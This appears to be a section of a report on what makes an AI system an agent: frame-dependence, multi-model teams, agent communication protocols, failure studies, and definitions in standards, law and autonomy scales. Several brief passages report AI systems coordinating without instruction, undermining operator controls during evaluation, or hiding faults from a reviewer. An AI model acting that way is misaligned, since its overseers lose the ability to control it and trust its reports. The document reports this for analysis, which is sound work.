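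"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" (Abel et al., 2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices we make when we judge it. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. The paper borrows Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Another is which variables to include when we look for the source of an action, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their algorithm's answer depends on this. We also have to choose what counts as having a goal, since a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as wanting the room to be at 20°C. The last choice is what counts as adapting. A fixed policy adapts if any change in output is enough, but not if it has to start responding differently to the same input.

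The refund system shows how much these choices matter:

| What we count as the system | Its supposed goal | What counts as adapting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network after training | Refunds, whatever the prompt | A change in the weights | Not an agent |
| The running process | The refund this customer asked for | A new plan after the shop replies | Agent |
| The network and its training process | A high training score | New weights when the rewards change | Agent |

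There can be good and bad reasons for choosing a frame. If every frame were equally good, it would be pointless to ask whether a system is an agent, since we could make almost anything an agent by choosing a suitable frame. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that someone has to make them, and they suggest that we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain a system. By that standard, the broken thermostat doesn't have a goal worth mentioning, because we can predict no more from "it wants 20°C" than from "it always outputs 20°C". This fits Russell and Norvig's view that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems.

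Some of the disagreement in the table is also only apparent, because the rows are about different systems. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case, since moving it changes which system is being discussed. The process that contains the network can be an agent even if the network isn't, just as a bus can carry passengers even though its engine can't.

Motion is relative too, and this doesn't make it meaningless. A passenger sitting still relative to a train can be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and anyone who says she is moving at 50 km/h relative to the track is wrong. Similarly, a claim about agency can be false once we have stated the frame. We can refute the claim that the network pursues refunds whatever the prompt by asking it to write an apology to the shop. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed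 from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame, let alone rules for converting between frames.

The frame-dependence argument gives us a reason to state the frame, but the question is still meaningful and measurement is still possible. Anyone who measures the 80% mouse by whether it gets the cheese will calculate a MEG of 0.19. People may disagree about which frame to use, since a shop that receives the refund system's emails and a developer choosing rewards for the next model want to know different things.

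## Do several language models working together form a multiagent system?

Developers often divide a task among several language models, or among several uses of the same one. Suppose the shop that delivered the parcel late wants a web page where customers can claim refunds. It buys a product in which one model's prompt tells it to plan the work, another's tells it to write the code and a third's tells it to review the result. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, fixes which of them runs when:

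1. The planner receives the shop's request and produces a list of steps.
2. The coder receives the list and writes the page.
3. The reviewer receives the list and the code, and returns either "approved" or a list of faults.
4. If there are faults, the orchestrator sends them to the coder and goes back to step 2. It stops after an approval or after three rounds.

All three may use the same network weights, in which case the reviewer differs from the coder only in the text of its context. Each may also have its own tool loop, so the coder might run tests before handing over the page.

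Many research papers call arrangements like this multiagent systems. A multiagent system consists of several autonomous agents that interact and may have different goals, so the name fits only if the planner, coder and reviewer are each autonomous.

### Testing the definition on a coding team

*Separate control* is mostly missing. The orchestrator controls when each model runs, what its context contains and what happens to its output. The coder can't send the planner a question about a step unless the developer provided for that. A coder with its own tool loop has a little autonomy within its turn, because it chooses some of its steps, as the refund system does.

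*Refusal* is harder to judge. The reviewer would have to decline to review the code at all, since "faults found" is one of the two verdicts the orchestrator expects. A model might do that if the page was meant to steal card numbers. But it has no other work to choose instead, and the orchestrator can run it again, which may produce a different response because sampling is random. In the Contract Net, by contrast, a carrier that declined to bid kept its van free for another job.

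The coder and the reviewer don't have *differing goals*, although one has instructions to finish the page and the other to find fault with it. Both work for the shop, and no outcome is good for one and bad for the other. They can still form a multiagent system, because multiagent researchers also study agents with a common goal, such as Smith's sensor nodes, which were all building the same map.

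The three have a *shared environment* if the coder edits files that the reviewer then opens. If the orchestrator only passes text from one model to the next, their environment is little more than the messages.

The coding team is therefore closer to distributed problem solving than to a multiagent system in the original sense. The term "multiagent system" now covers both, but calling the team's parts autonomous overstates their independence.

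In a case with fewer models, the customer's refund system emails the shop, which has its own language model with tools to answer complaints.

| | Planner, coder and reviewer | The customer's system and the shop's system |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One orchestrator runs all three | Each side runs its own program |
| Refusal | Only what training or the orchestrator allows for | Either side can reject an offer or stop replying |
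| Goals | Shared | In conflict over £46 |
| Private information | Whatever the orchestrator leaves out of a context | Each side's records and the least it would accept |
| Shared environment | Code files, or only messages | The order, the emails and the shop's published terms |

The second arrangement fits the definition much better, though nobody designed it as a system at all.

### Four gaps between the name and the systems

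*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems made up of several language models lack autonomy, social interaction and structured environments. It is a position paper from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and its eight authors include Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck.

They classified the environments in 112 papers on benchmarks and evaluation published between 2023 and April 2025, and read over 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour. They also searched for work on agents that act asynchronously, meaning without waiting for one another, and found 22 examples. For comparison, they mention a public list of more than 1,400 articles on such systems. The two collections differ, so 22 in 1,400 is not an exact proportion, but it is so small that a few missed papers would hardly matter.

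The first gap La Malfa and colleagues describe concerns *social behaviour*. They accept that language models are reactive and proactive, but say that models don't direct these abilities at other agents. Developers train each model separately to answer users, give it a role through a prompt, and rely on an orchestrator to make it cooperate. Many of the resulting systems amount to a majority vote.

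Voting can work well, which makes it easy to mistake for teamwork. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7 and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If several models are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, as copies of one network might, their majority vote is also right only 70% of the time. Voting can improve accuracy when their mistakes differ, but this gain comes from counting answers, and the models never interact. Outperforming a single model therefore doesn't show that a team of models has any social ability.

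La Malfa and colleagues object that designers of *environments* assume every participant will be a language model that reads and writes text. Multiagent researchers traditionally assume little about who will take part, so a person, a rule-based program and a robot could share one environment. They also object that most of the environments in the survey were deterministic, while language models are not. An agent can act at random in a deterministic world, but each agent's environment includes the other agents, so an unpredictable reviewer makes the coder's environment unpredictable too. In CAMEL, a 2023 system in which two models instruct each other, the models sometimes swapped roles by accident or got stuck exchanging messages forever.

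On *coordination and communication*, they find that models usually take turns or work side by side without interrupting each other. If the planner changes the plan while the coder is still writing, standard solutions from older research on concurrent systems include storing the new plan until the coder is ready or telling the planner to send it later. The orchestrator avoids the problem by never running both at once, which wastes time. The models also communicate in ordinary language, which takes a lot of computation to generate and is often ambiguous.

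The last gap is in the study of *emergent behaviour*, which belongs to a whole system and not to any part alone. Researchers have let simulated societies of language models run for a long time and then reported the most interesting things that happened. Only a few of the 60 or so papers defined a clear way to measure emergence, so it is hard to tell coordination from coincidence. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the objection that biologists studying flocks and economists studying market crashes also rely on observation.

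They also acknowledge that an orchestrator may be all that most products need. This seems right for the coding team, since the shop wants a working page and would gain nothing from a coder that could negotiate. A further objection to their proposed remedy, training models from the beginning to cooperate and compete, is that it requires more than classic agents could do. A carrier in the Contract Net declined a job that would lose money because a programmer had written a rule for it, and nobody considered it less of an agent for that reason.

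### Renamed concepts and unused tools

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, objects to new names for old ideas. He argues that "agentic AI" usually means intelligent agents and that "multiagentic" systems are just multiagent systems. One of his examples is IBM's description of agentic AI in a smart home, where an overall system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances to save energy. Distributed AI researchers have studied such arrangements for decades, as well as the common design in which a planning model assigns subtasks to other models and collects their reports.

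Botti says developers whose language models interact should recognise that they have built a multiagent system, but La Malfa and colleagues would deny that many of them have. Both define a multiagent system by the autonomy of its members, but Botti assumes the models have it. He also writes that no agent in such a system can achieve the overall objectives alone. The coding team may not meet this condition, because one model could probably plan, write and review the page by itself.

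He does think the new systems add something. A classic belief-desire-intention agent could use only the plans in its library, while a language model can break down an instruction that nobody anticipated. He worries that developers who don't know the older work will spend years solving the same problems again.

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) list ten concepts from multiagent research and judge that current systems use four of them in a weak form: communication protocols, joint planning, game theory and reasoning about what others believe. They mark the other six as absent, rarely used or not explicit. These include negotiation, voting, social norms and keeping track of whom to trust. The ratings are their own judgement and don't come from a survey.

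In their example of voting, calendar programs arrange a meeting. A program could offer only its owner's favourite time and so force the others to accept it. The designer can prevent this by requiring each program to offer several times. If votes are public, a program may also gain by waiting to see how the others vote, so the designer might hide the votes until all the programs have voted. More intelligent programs would still have these problems, and might be better at exploiting the rules.

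A manager can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but the secretary can refuse to bring it to the manager's home, because the role covers only the first request. Dignum and Dignum doubt that models can learn such limits reliably from text, since people rarely break norms, and when they do, they do so in many different ways.

Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent and using a language model for particular parts. For the refund claim, an explicit program might store the goal and the least the customer would accept, while the model writes the emails. The program could then reject a £20 offer however persuasive the shop's message was. But they also say that true agency emerges only in relation to others, which seems too strong, because a robot exploring a cave alone can have goals and change its plans.

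### Messages that state their purpose

Multiagent researchers designed languages in which a program states what kind of act a message performs. They took the idea from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied how people use words to ask, promise and order. One such language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) from the early 1990s, labels each message with a "performative", such as *ask* or *tell*.

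Dignum and Dignum give a case where the label matters. Someone wants to avoid a guest who is visiting the university tomorrow. His assistant program asks the host's assistant when the guest will arrive. He wants the host's assistant to look in its own records, and certainly not to ask the guest and mention who wants to know. In KQML the question might look like this invented message:

```
(ask-one
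  :sender     ben-assistant
  :receiver   host-assistant
  :reply-with q1
  :language   KIF
  :ontology   university-visits
  :content    "(arrival-time guest-7 ?time)")
```

The performative *ask-one* requests one answer from what is already in the receiver's knowledge base. Asking the receiver to find out something it doesn't know requires a different performative. The ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines "arrival-time", and the question itself is written in KIF.

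The Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA-ACL) succeeded KQML and has a similar format. It includes an act for saying no. A simplified refusal would be:

```
(refuse
  :sender      host-assistant
  :receiver    ben-assistant
  :in-reply-to q1
  :content     "((action host-assistant (give-arrival guest-7))
                 (confidential guest-7))")
```

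The content names the action and the reason for refusing it. Ben's assistant can process this without interpreting any English.

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, is one of several recent standards that let language model systems from different developers exchange messages. Without the fields that identify the conversation and the sender's role, the same question might be:

```
{
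  "messageId": "q1",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "When does the guest arrive tomorrow?
               Please check only your own records." }
  ]
}
```

A program can check that this message is well formed, but the restriction to existing records is now written in English, so the receiving model has to interpret it correctly and follow it.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 current protocols and finds that most deliver and format messages increasingly well but do little to ensure that both sides understand them the same way. If one system sends another a request to book a flight to Springfield, the protocol has no built-in way to establish which Springfield is meant. Developers deal with such problems in prompts and extra code, which they then have to maintain.

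The older languages, however, relied on vocabularies that people wrote by hand, so an assistant without the "university-visits" ontology could not have answered Ben's question. A language model can answer almost any wording of the question, and can ask "Which Springfield?" without a rule for it in the protocol. Some protocols try to combine the advantages of both. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, classified nine protocols and found two that let participants negotiate a message format while running.

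A performative doesn't guarantee that the receiving program will respond correctly either. The host's assistant could receive *ask-one* and telephone the guest anyway if its programmer had ignored the standard. But the standard makes this a clear error, whereas people could argue about whether a model that misread an English request had broken any rule.

A classic knowledge base also had a "tell" operation, which stored a new fact for later use. *Contemporary Agent Technology* points out that language models have no proper equivalent. If the shop's model promises a refund, the surrounding program therefore has to save the promise.

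### How teams of models fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, report that teams of models often do only minimally better than single-agent systems on popular benchmarks. To find out why, they worked with human experts to analyse 150 traces (records of complete runs) and identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled most of a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks.

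| Group of failures | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step, or losing the conversation history | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting a conversation for no reason | 32.3% |
| Checking the result | Approving work without testing it properly | 23.5% |

La Malfa and colleagues cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* as evidence that models lack social ability. They attribute 37% of the failures to misalignment and poor coordination, a figure probably from an earlier version of the paper. The paper's results only partly support their claim. The largest group of failures comes from design faults that could occur in a single tool loop, which suggests that many of these teams fail in the same way as other complicated software. The models studied are also old by now, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models may fail less often or for other reasons.

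*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which models failed when estimating probabilities together. When they worked in a chain, the later models never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, but the chain still produced a confident answer. Pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view when the models criticised each other. These are single cases, but they show that adding a reviewer may not add an independent opinion.

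*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Flattery, stubborn refusal to revise an answer and poor sharing of information were all extremely rare. A human committee might well have more trouble with these than with losing track of the conversation.

The best evidence that the definition matters in practice comes from systems with separate owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the teams in Cemri and colleagues' study shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and instead examines agents that keep private information and act for different principals, the people or organisations they represent. Three of the earlier kinds of failure do not arise there, because repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation all presuppose a shared process. Other kinds of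 failure appear only when the principals are separate.

The arrangement also affects what counts as a failure. If the coder hides a known fault from the reviewer, the team has failed, but if the shop's system hides the largest refund it would agree to, it is doing its job for the shop. A developer who tested both arrangements with the same checklist would count good bargaining as an error, or miss a real error, such as the customer's system revealing that she would settle for £20.

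### Working without taking turns

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence against one of the four gaps. It presents software that runs several strands of the same language model at once. For example, one strand can reason about a problem while another summarises the reasoning for the user. The models needed no special training for this.

In one experiment, a model watched a stream of computer logs for problems such as memory leaks. The researchers compared several versions of the same model on 34 tasks:

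| Version | Correct | Share of the log seen before answering | Processing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, then answers | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| Works in sequence, may answer early | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
| Works asynchronously | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

The asynchronous version gave slightly fewer correct answers than the one that read everything, but it used less than half as many steps and answered much sooner. There were only 34 tasks, so a difference of two or three correct answers could be luck. The models could also write their own arrangement of strands, though not yet reliably.

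These results suggest that language models take turns because of the software around them, not because of a fixed limit in the models. The strands still aren't separate agents. They share memory, and one can read another's unfinished reasoning, so they have even less privacy than the planner, coder and reviewer. Yakushev and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as one agent.

In August 2026, METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated and coordinated without being instructed to. This is evidence against the view that models cooperate only because an orchestrator or a prompt makes them. If agents can do this, the developer's plan for a system is not enough to determine whether it is multiagent. Someone also has to read the messages the agents exchanged and check whether any agent ever refused a request.

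## What depends on whether a language model is called an agent?

Calling the refund system an agent would not change the emails it sends the shop, but it can affect how researchers compare systems, which official rules seem to apply, whom people blame when something goes wrong, and how closely people supervise the software.

### Does research need a stricter definition?

Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the word now hinders research. Her main example is two papers from the same AI conference that both have "agent" in the title but use methods with almost nothing in common. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train programs that play hide-and-seek and look for treasure.

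Bent thinks inconsistent definitions of "agent" cause trouble in evaluation and communication. Benchmark designers each test what they assume an agent should do, so scores from different benchmarks may measure different things, and results are harder to reproduce. Outside research, companies and journalists give the public conflicting definitions, which can then reach policymakers. She cites one advocacy group that rates systems on "agentiality", or how far a user has authorised the system to represent them. Writers on public policy have already picked up that definition, although most researchers' definitions don't concern representation.

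She proposes that a system must meet three conditions to count as an agent:

- *Environmental impact:* its actions change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way.
- *Goal-directed behaviour:* it pursues objectives through several planned steps and adapts its goals to the environment.
- *State awareness:* it keeps an up-to-date representation of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

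Bent then grades any system that qualifies on five dimensions, each with a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. Her examples show how far apart the ends are:

| Dimension | Threshold level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A robot arm picks up parts from set places | A household robot cooks and cleans |
| Goal complexity | An inventory system reorganises a warehouse when stock changes | A teaching system sets and revises goals for each student |
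| Temporal coherence | A smart home remembers recent preferences | A research system draws on experiments that failed months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier updates in occasional training sessions | A traffic system learns continuously and applies lessons from one district to another |
| Autonomy | A trading program halts when it meets a known error | A factory controller devises a response to an unfamiliar breakdown |

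She rates a personal assistant built on a language model as intermediate on everything except learning, where she puts it at the threshold. The refund system would probably get similar grades. A robot vacuum cleaner reaches the intermediate level on temporal coherence and autonomy, because it stores a map and returns to its charger, but it does worse on the rest.

The grades are more convincing than the conditions. Bent excludes basic chatbots because they only turn inputs into outputs, but in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot raised donations to charity, which is a measurable change in the world. Bent also requires goals that adapt instead of "fixed optimization targets". A program that learns hide-and-seek by maximising a fixed reward might fail that condition, though reinforcement learning researchers have called such programs agents for decades. The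 medical models might fail the first condition if they only recommend a diagnosis. So possibly neither paper in her example is about agents by her own definition.

The history of the field mostly supports Wooldridge and Jennings's more relaxed view that terminology hardly matters if people are building useful software. Researchers developed the Contract Net, belief-desire-intention programs and much of reinforcement learning without agreeing on what an agent is. Anyone who reads past the titles of Bent's two papers is also unlikely to confuse them. Bent shows that definitions conflict, but gives no case in which the conflict made a replication fail or a policy go wrong.

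The loose term does more harm when people compare results without reading the methods. Suppose agents succeed 80% of the time on a benchmark for choosing the right tool and 40% of the time on one for settling a complaint over several days. A manager who knows only that "agents" scored 80% and 40% can't tell which number applies to her refund system. Bent recommends that researchers and benchmark designers state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree. This would help the manager even if nobody accepted the three conditions. Bent hopes researchers will adopt the framework because they find it useful, and doesn't propose to enforce her definition.

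### What do official definitions cover?

Standards bodies and governments need wording that many organisations can apply, and they have made quite different choices.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". This is roughly Russell and Norvig's definition with goals added. "Automated" means only that a system functions without human intervention under specified conditions. The standard's notes on "task" count creating a translation as an action, so a model that writes a refund letter in a single completion arguably qualifies as an AI agent.

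The same ISO/IEC standard defines autonomy much more strictly. An autonomous system must be able to change its own goal, or the area it was meant to work in, without outside intervention or supervision. The refund system can change its argument when the shop refuses, but it can't decide to pursue something other than the refund, so under the standard it is an agent but not an autonomous one. Wooldridge, by contrast, made autonomy part of the definition of an agent, which makes the phrase "autonomous agent" almost redundant in his usage.

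The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, doesn't define "agent". In *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of official definitions, Osmond and Jego (2026) explain that the Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system. Such a system is machine-based, operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. That definition covers a language model that produces a single completion as well as one that calls tools in a loop. One advantage is that a company can't escape the Act by calling its agent a tool.

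Osmond and Jego object that the Act assigns duties by the system's intended purpose and by two roles, the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. They describe a company that takes a language model with public weights, puts it in a tool loop and gives it access to a live database. The company is formally a deployer, but it has created most of the risk. Article 25 of the Act partly deals with this by treating a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. But most customer service software is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the rule may not help the shop's customers.

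The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a working paper on these terms, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). According to the OECD's online summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer with little supervision. The refund system would be an AI agent but not agentic AI. The planner, coder and reviewer might count as agentic AI if each is an agent, but that is doubtful unless each has its own tools.

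The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same two terms as synonyms. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools" for taking discretionary actions. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots, and systems that look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. A chatbot that searches the web for a restaurant fits Willison's definition while it searches, but it is outside NIST's request because searching makes no lasting changes.

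| Official text and term | Single completion | Tool loop that sends emails |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, "AI agent" | Arguably covered | Covered |
| ISO/IEC, "autonomous" | Not covered | Not covered unless it can change its own goal or domain |
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | Covered | Covered |
| OECD, "AI agent" | Probably not: it has little autonomy and can't adapt to changes | Covered |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Not covered | Covered only if several agents coordinate |
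| NIST, "AI agent system" | Not covered | Covered |

These texts also have different purposes. The EU's definition determines who has legal duties, while NIST was only asking for comments on security, so NIST's request doesn't prove that chatbots are not agents in law. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications, but the new term doesn't change what a system can do.

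### Acting for someone and being responsible

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and it refused to pay him.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The outcome depended little on the chatbot's design, since Moffatt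 would have had much the same claim if an ordinary web page had given him the wrong information. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

The airline had also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person. If a shop authorises a sales agent to agree prices, the shop generally has to honour them. So if the chatbot had been Air Canada's agent in this sense, that would normally have strengthened Moffatt's case. To avoid liability, Air Canada needed the chatbot to be responsible instead of the airline, which doesn't follow from the chatbot being an agent in any sense of the word.

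A human representative can be held responsible for what she does on someone's behalf. An estate agent who lies to a buyer may have to pay damages herself and may lose her licence. The refund system also acts for someone, but it has no money, licence or legal standing, so holding it responsible would leave the injured party with nothing. If it wrongly told the shop that the parcel never came, the shop would have to seek compensation from the customer, the company that sold her the system or the developer of the model. Which of them should pay depends on what each knew, promised and controlled.

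Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm they are being sued over. The law applies to AI systems in general, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a product is an agent. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault.

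Osmond and Jego claim that an agent's intermediate steps are "inherently unforeseeable" to its developer, because the model chooses them while it runs. If courts excused developers for that reason, a company could bring back much the same argument about autonomy by saying that it couldn't foresee the harm. But courts commonly ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not every step that led to it. The refund system's developer can easily predict that a model with access to email will sometimes send a false statement, even without knowing which sentence it will write on pass 5.

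People also need to know what happened before they can assign responsibility. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes guidance from October 2026 that calls for each agent to have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. It also calls for a record of actions that the agent can't alter. Agents often use shared or borrowed passwords, so it may be impossible to tell what acted and with whose authority. If the refund system and the customer both send messages from her account, the shop can't tell which of them accepted the voucher. A separate identity would solve that problem without making the software responsible for the result.

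### Does the wording change trust or blame?

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* that, overall, people were no more likely to trust AI products described in human-like language. They were testing the common assumption that such language makes the public trust AI too much. The 954 participants were randomly assigned to read descriptions of fictitious AI products with or without human-like wording, which included language about agency. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and wording type than on human-like wording alone.

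This is evidence against a simple rule that the word "agent" raises trust. But the participants were reading about imaginary products, and people who use a product every day may react differently. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined whether 410 participants took a model's advice. They rated the model's mental capacities and could then revise their answers to a task after seeing its suggestions. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, tended to take less. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that describing a model differently would change anyone's behaviour, but it suggests that different human-like qualities can be associated with trust in opposite ways.

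Wording seems to have a clearer effect on whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people accounts of how an artwork came about, describing the AI either as a tool the artist used or as an agent that created the work. When the AI sounded like an agent, people held the artist less responsible and the technologist who developed the system more responsible, even without a change in the facts about who had done what.

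The result gives companies a reason to choose their words strategically, even though responsibility for a picture is less serious than blame for a financial loss and a tribunal hears more evidence than a short description provides. After an accident, a company using someone else's model might call it an agent, while the developer might prefer to call it a tool.

Calling a language model an "agent" can also mislead people about what a product does. A customer who hears that an "agent" is handling her complaint may reasonably expect it to contact the shop and chase a reply. If the product only generates a letter in a single completion, the deadline may pass with the letter unsent, and the customer may blame the model for failing to do something it had no way of doing.

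Calling the refund system a tool causes the opposite problem. "She used a tool to write to the shop" suggests that she chose the words, or at least read them, but she was at work, and nobody approved the first two emails before the system sent them. Her later approval of the voucher covered only the final message. A company that thinks of the product as writing software might also fail to check which accounts it can use or how to stop it. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST and two US security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for developers to follow when agents act without instruction during training or evaluation and undermine the operator's controls. A developer who believed that its software did only what someone told it to do would see no need for these practices.

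### Grading autonomy instead of applying a label

Several researchers propose to describe how much a system controls instead of deciding whether it is an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use five levels. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the shop:

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It drafts a letter for the program to display |
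| Router | Which path the program takes | It sends a complaint to refunds or technical support |
| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what details | It looks up an order by name or number |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | It pursues a refund over several days |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | It writes a program to contact every shop the customer has used |

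Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises as people give up more control. One reason is that errors accumulate. If each of the refund system's nine passes had a 0.95 probability of being correct, independently of the others, the probability that all nine were correct would be 0.95^9, or about 0.63. The odds would be better if the model noticed and corrected its own mistakes. If it built on an early mistake instead, it could do much more damage than a single bad letter would.

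The paper "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines these agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". That qualification matters because many coding products write and run new code only inside a restricted environment with no access to anything valuable. By the short description in the table, such a product is at the top level, yet it may be less dangerous than a multi-step agent with access to a bank account. Risk can also be high at a low level. A router that sorts emergency calls controls only one choice, but a wrong choice could lead to someone's death.

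*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) avoids this problem by grading four dimensions separately: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. This gives each system a profile instead of a single rank. The emergency router would have low autonomy but considerable efficacy, and the coding product in a restricted environment would be roughly the reverse. But two profiles may not have an obvious order, so a regulator who wants to inspect the riskiest systems first would still have to decide how much each dimension counts.

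In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead grade autonomy by the user's role, which goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as autonomy increases. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from how capable the system is. This fits the refund system well, because if the company let it accept any offer it judged reasonable and tell the customer only afterwards, she would become an observer without any change to the language model. The scale is less informative about third parties such as the shop, which receives the emails whichever role the customer has.

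Osmond and Jego reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels. They argue that a system becomes agentic when developers run a model in a loop with tools instead of running it once, and that a powerful model that only generates text has "zero agency". Adding a loop does make a large difference, but their own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. Two systems with the same loop can differ greatly in how often a person has to approve an action.

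Their practical worry about levels is stronger. They warn that if regulators apply the term "agentic AI" only to the most advanced systems, such as those with several coordinated agents, the rules won't cover a single model that plans and acts through tools, even though it already poses the same kind of risk. Any rule that begins at a particular level also rewards companies for staying just below it. A developer could add a button for the customer to approve each email, knowing that most customers will press it without reading. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the customer would then be an approver instead of an observer, but the shop would receive the same emails.
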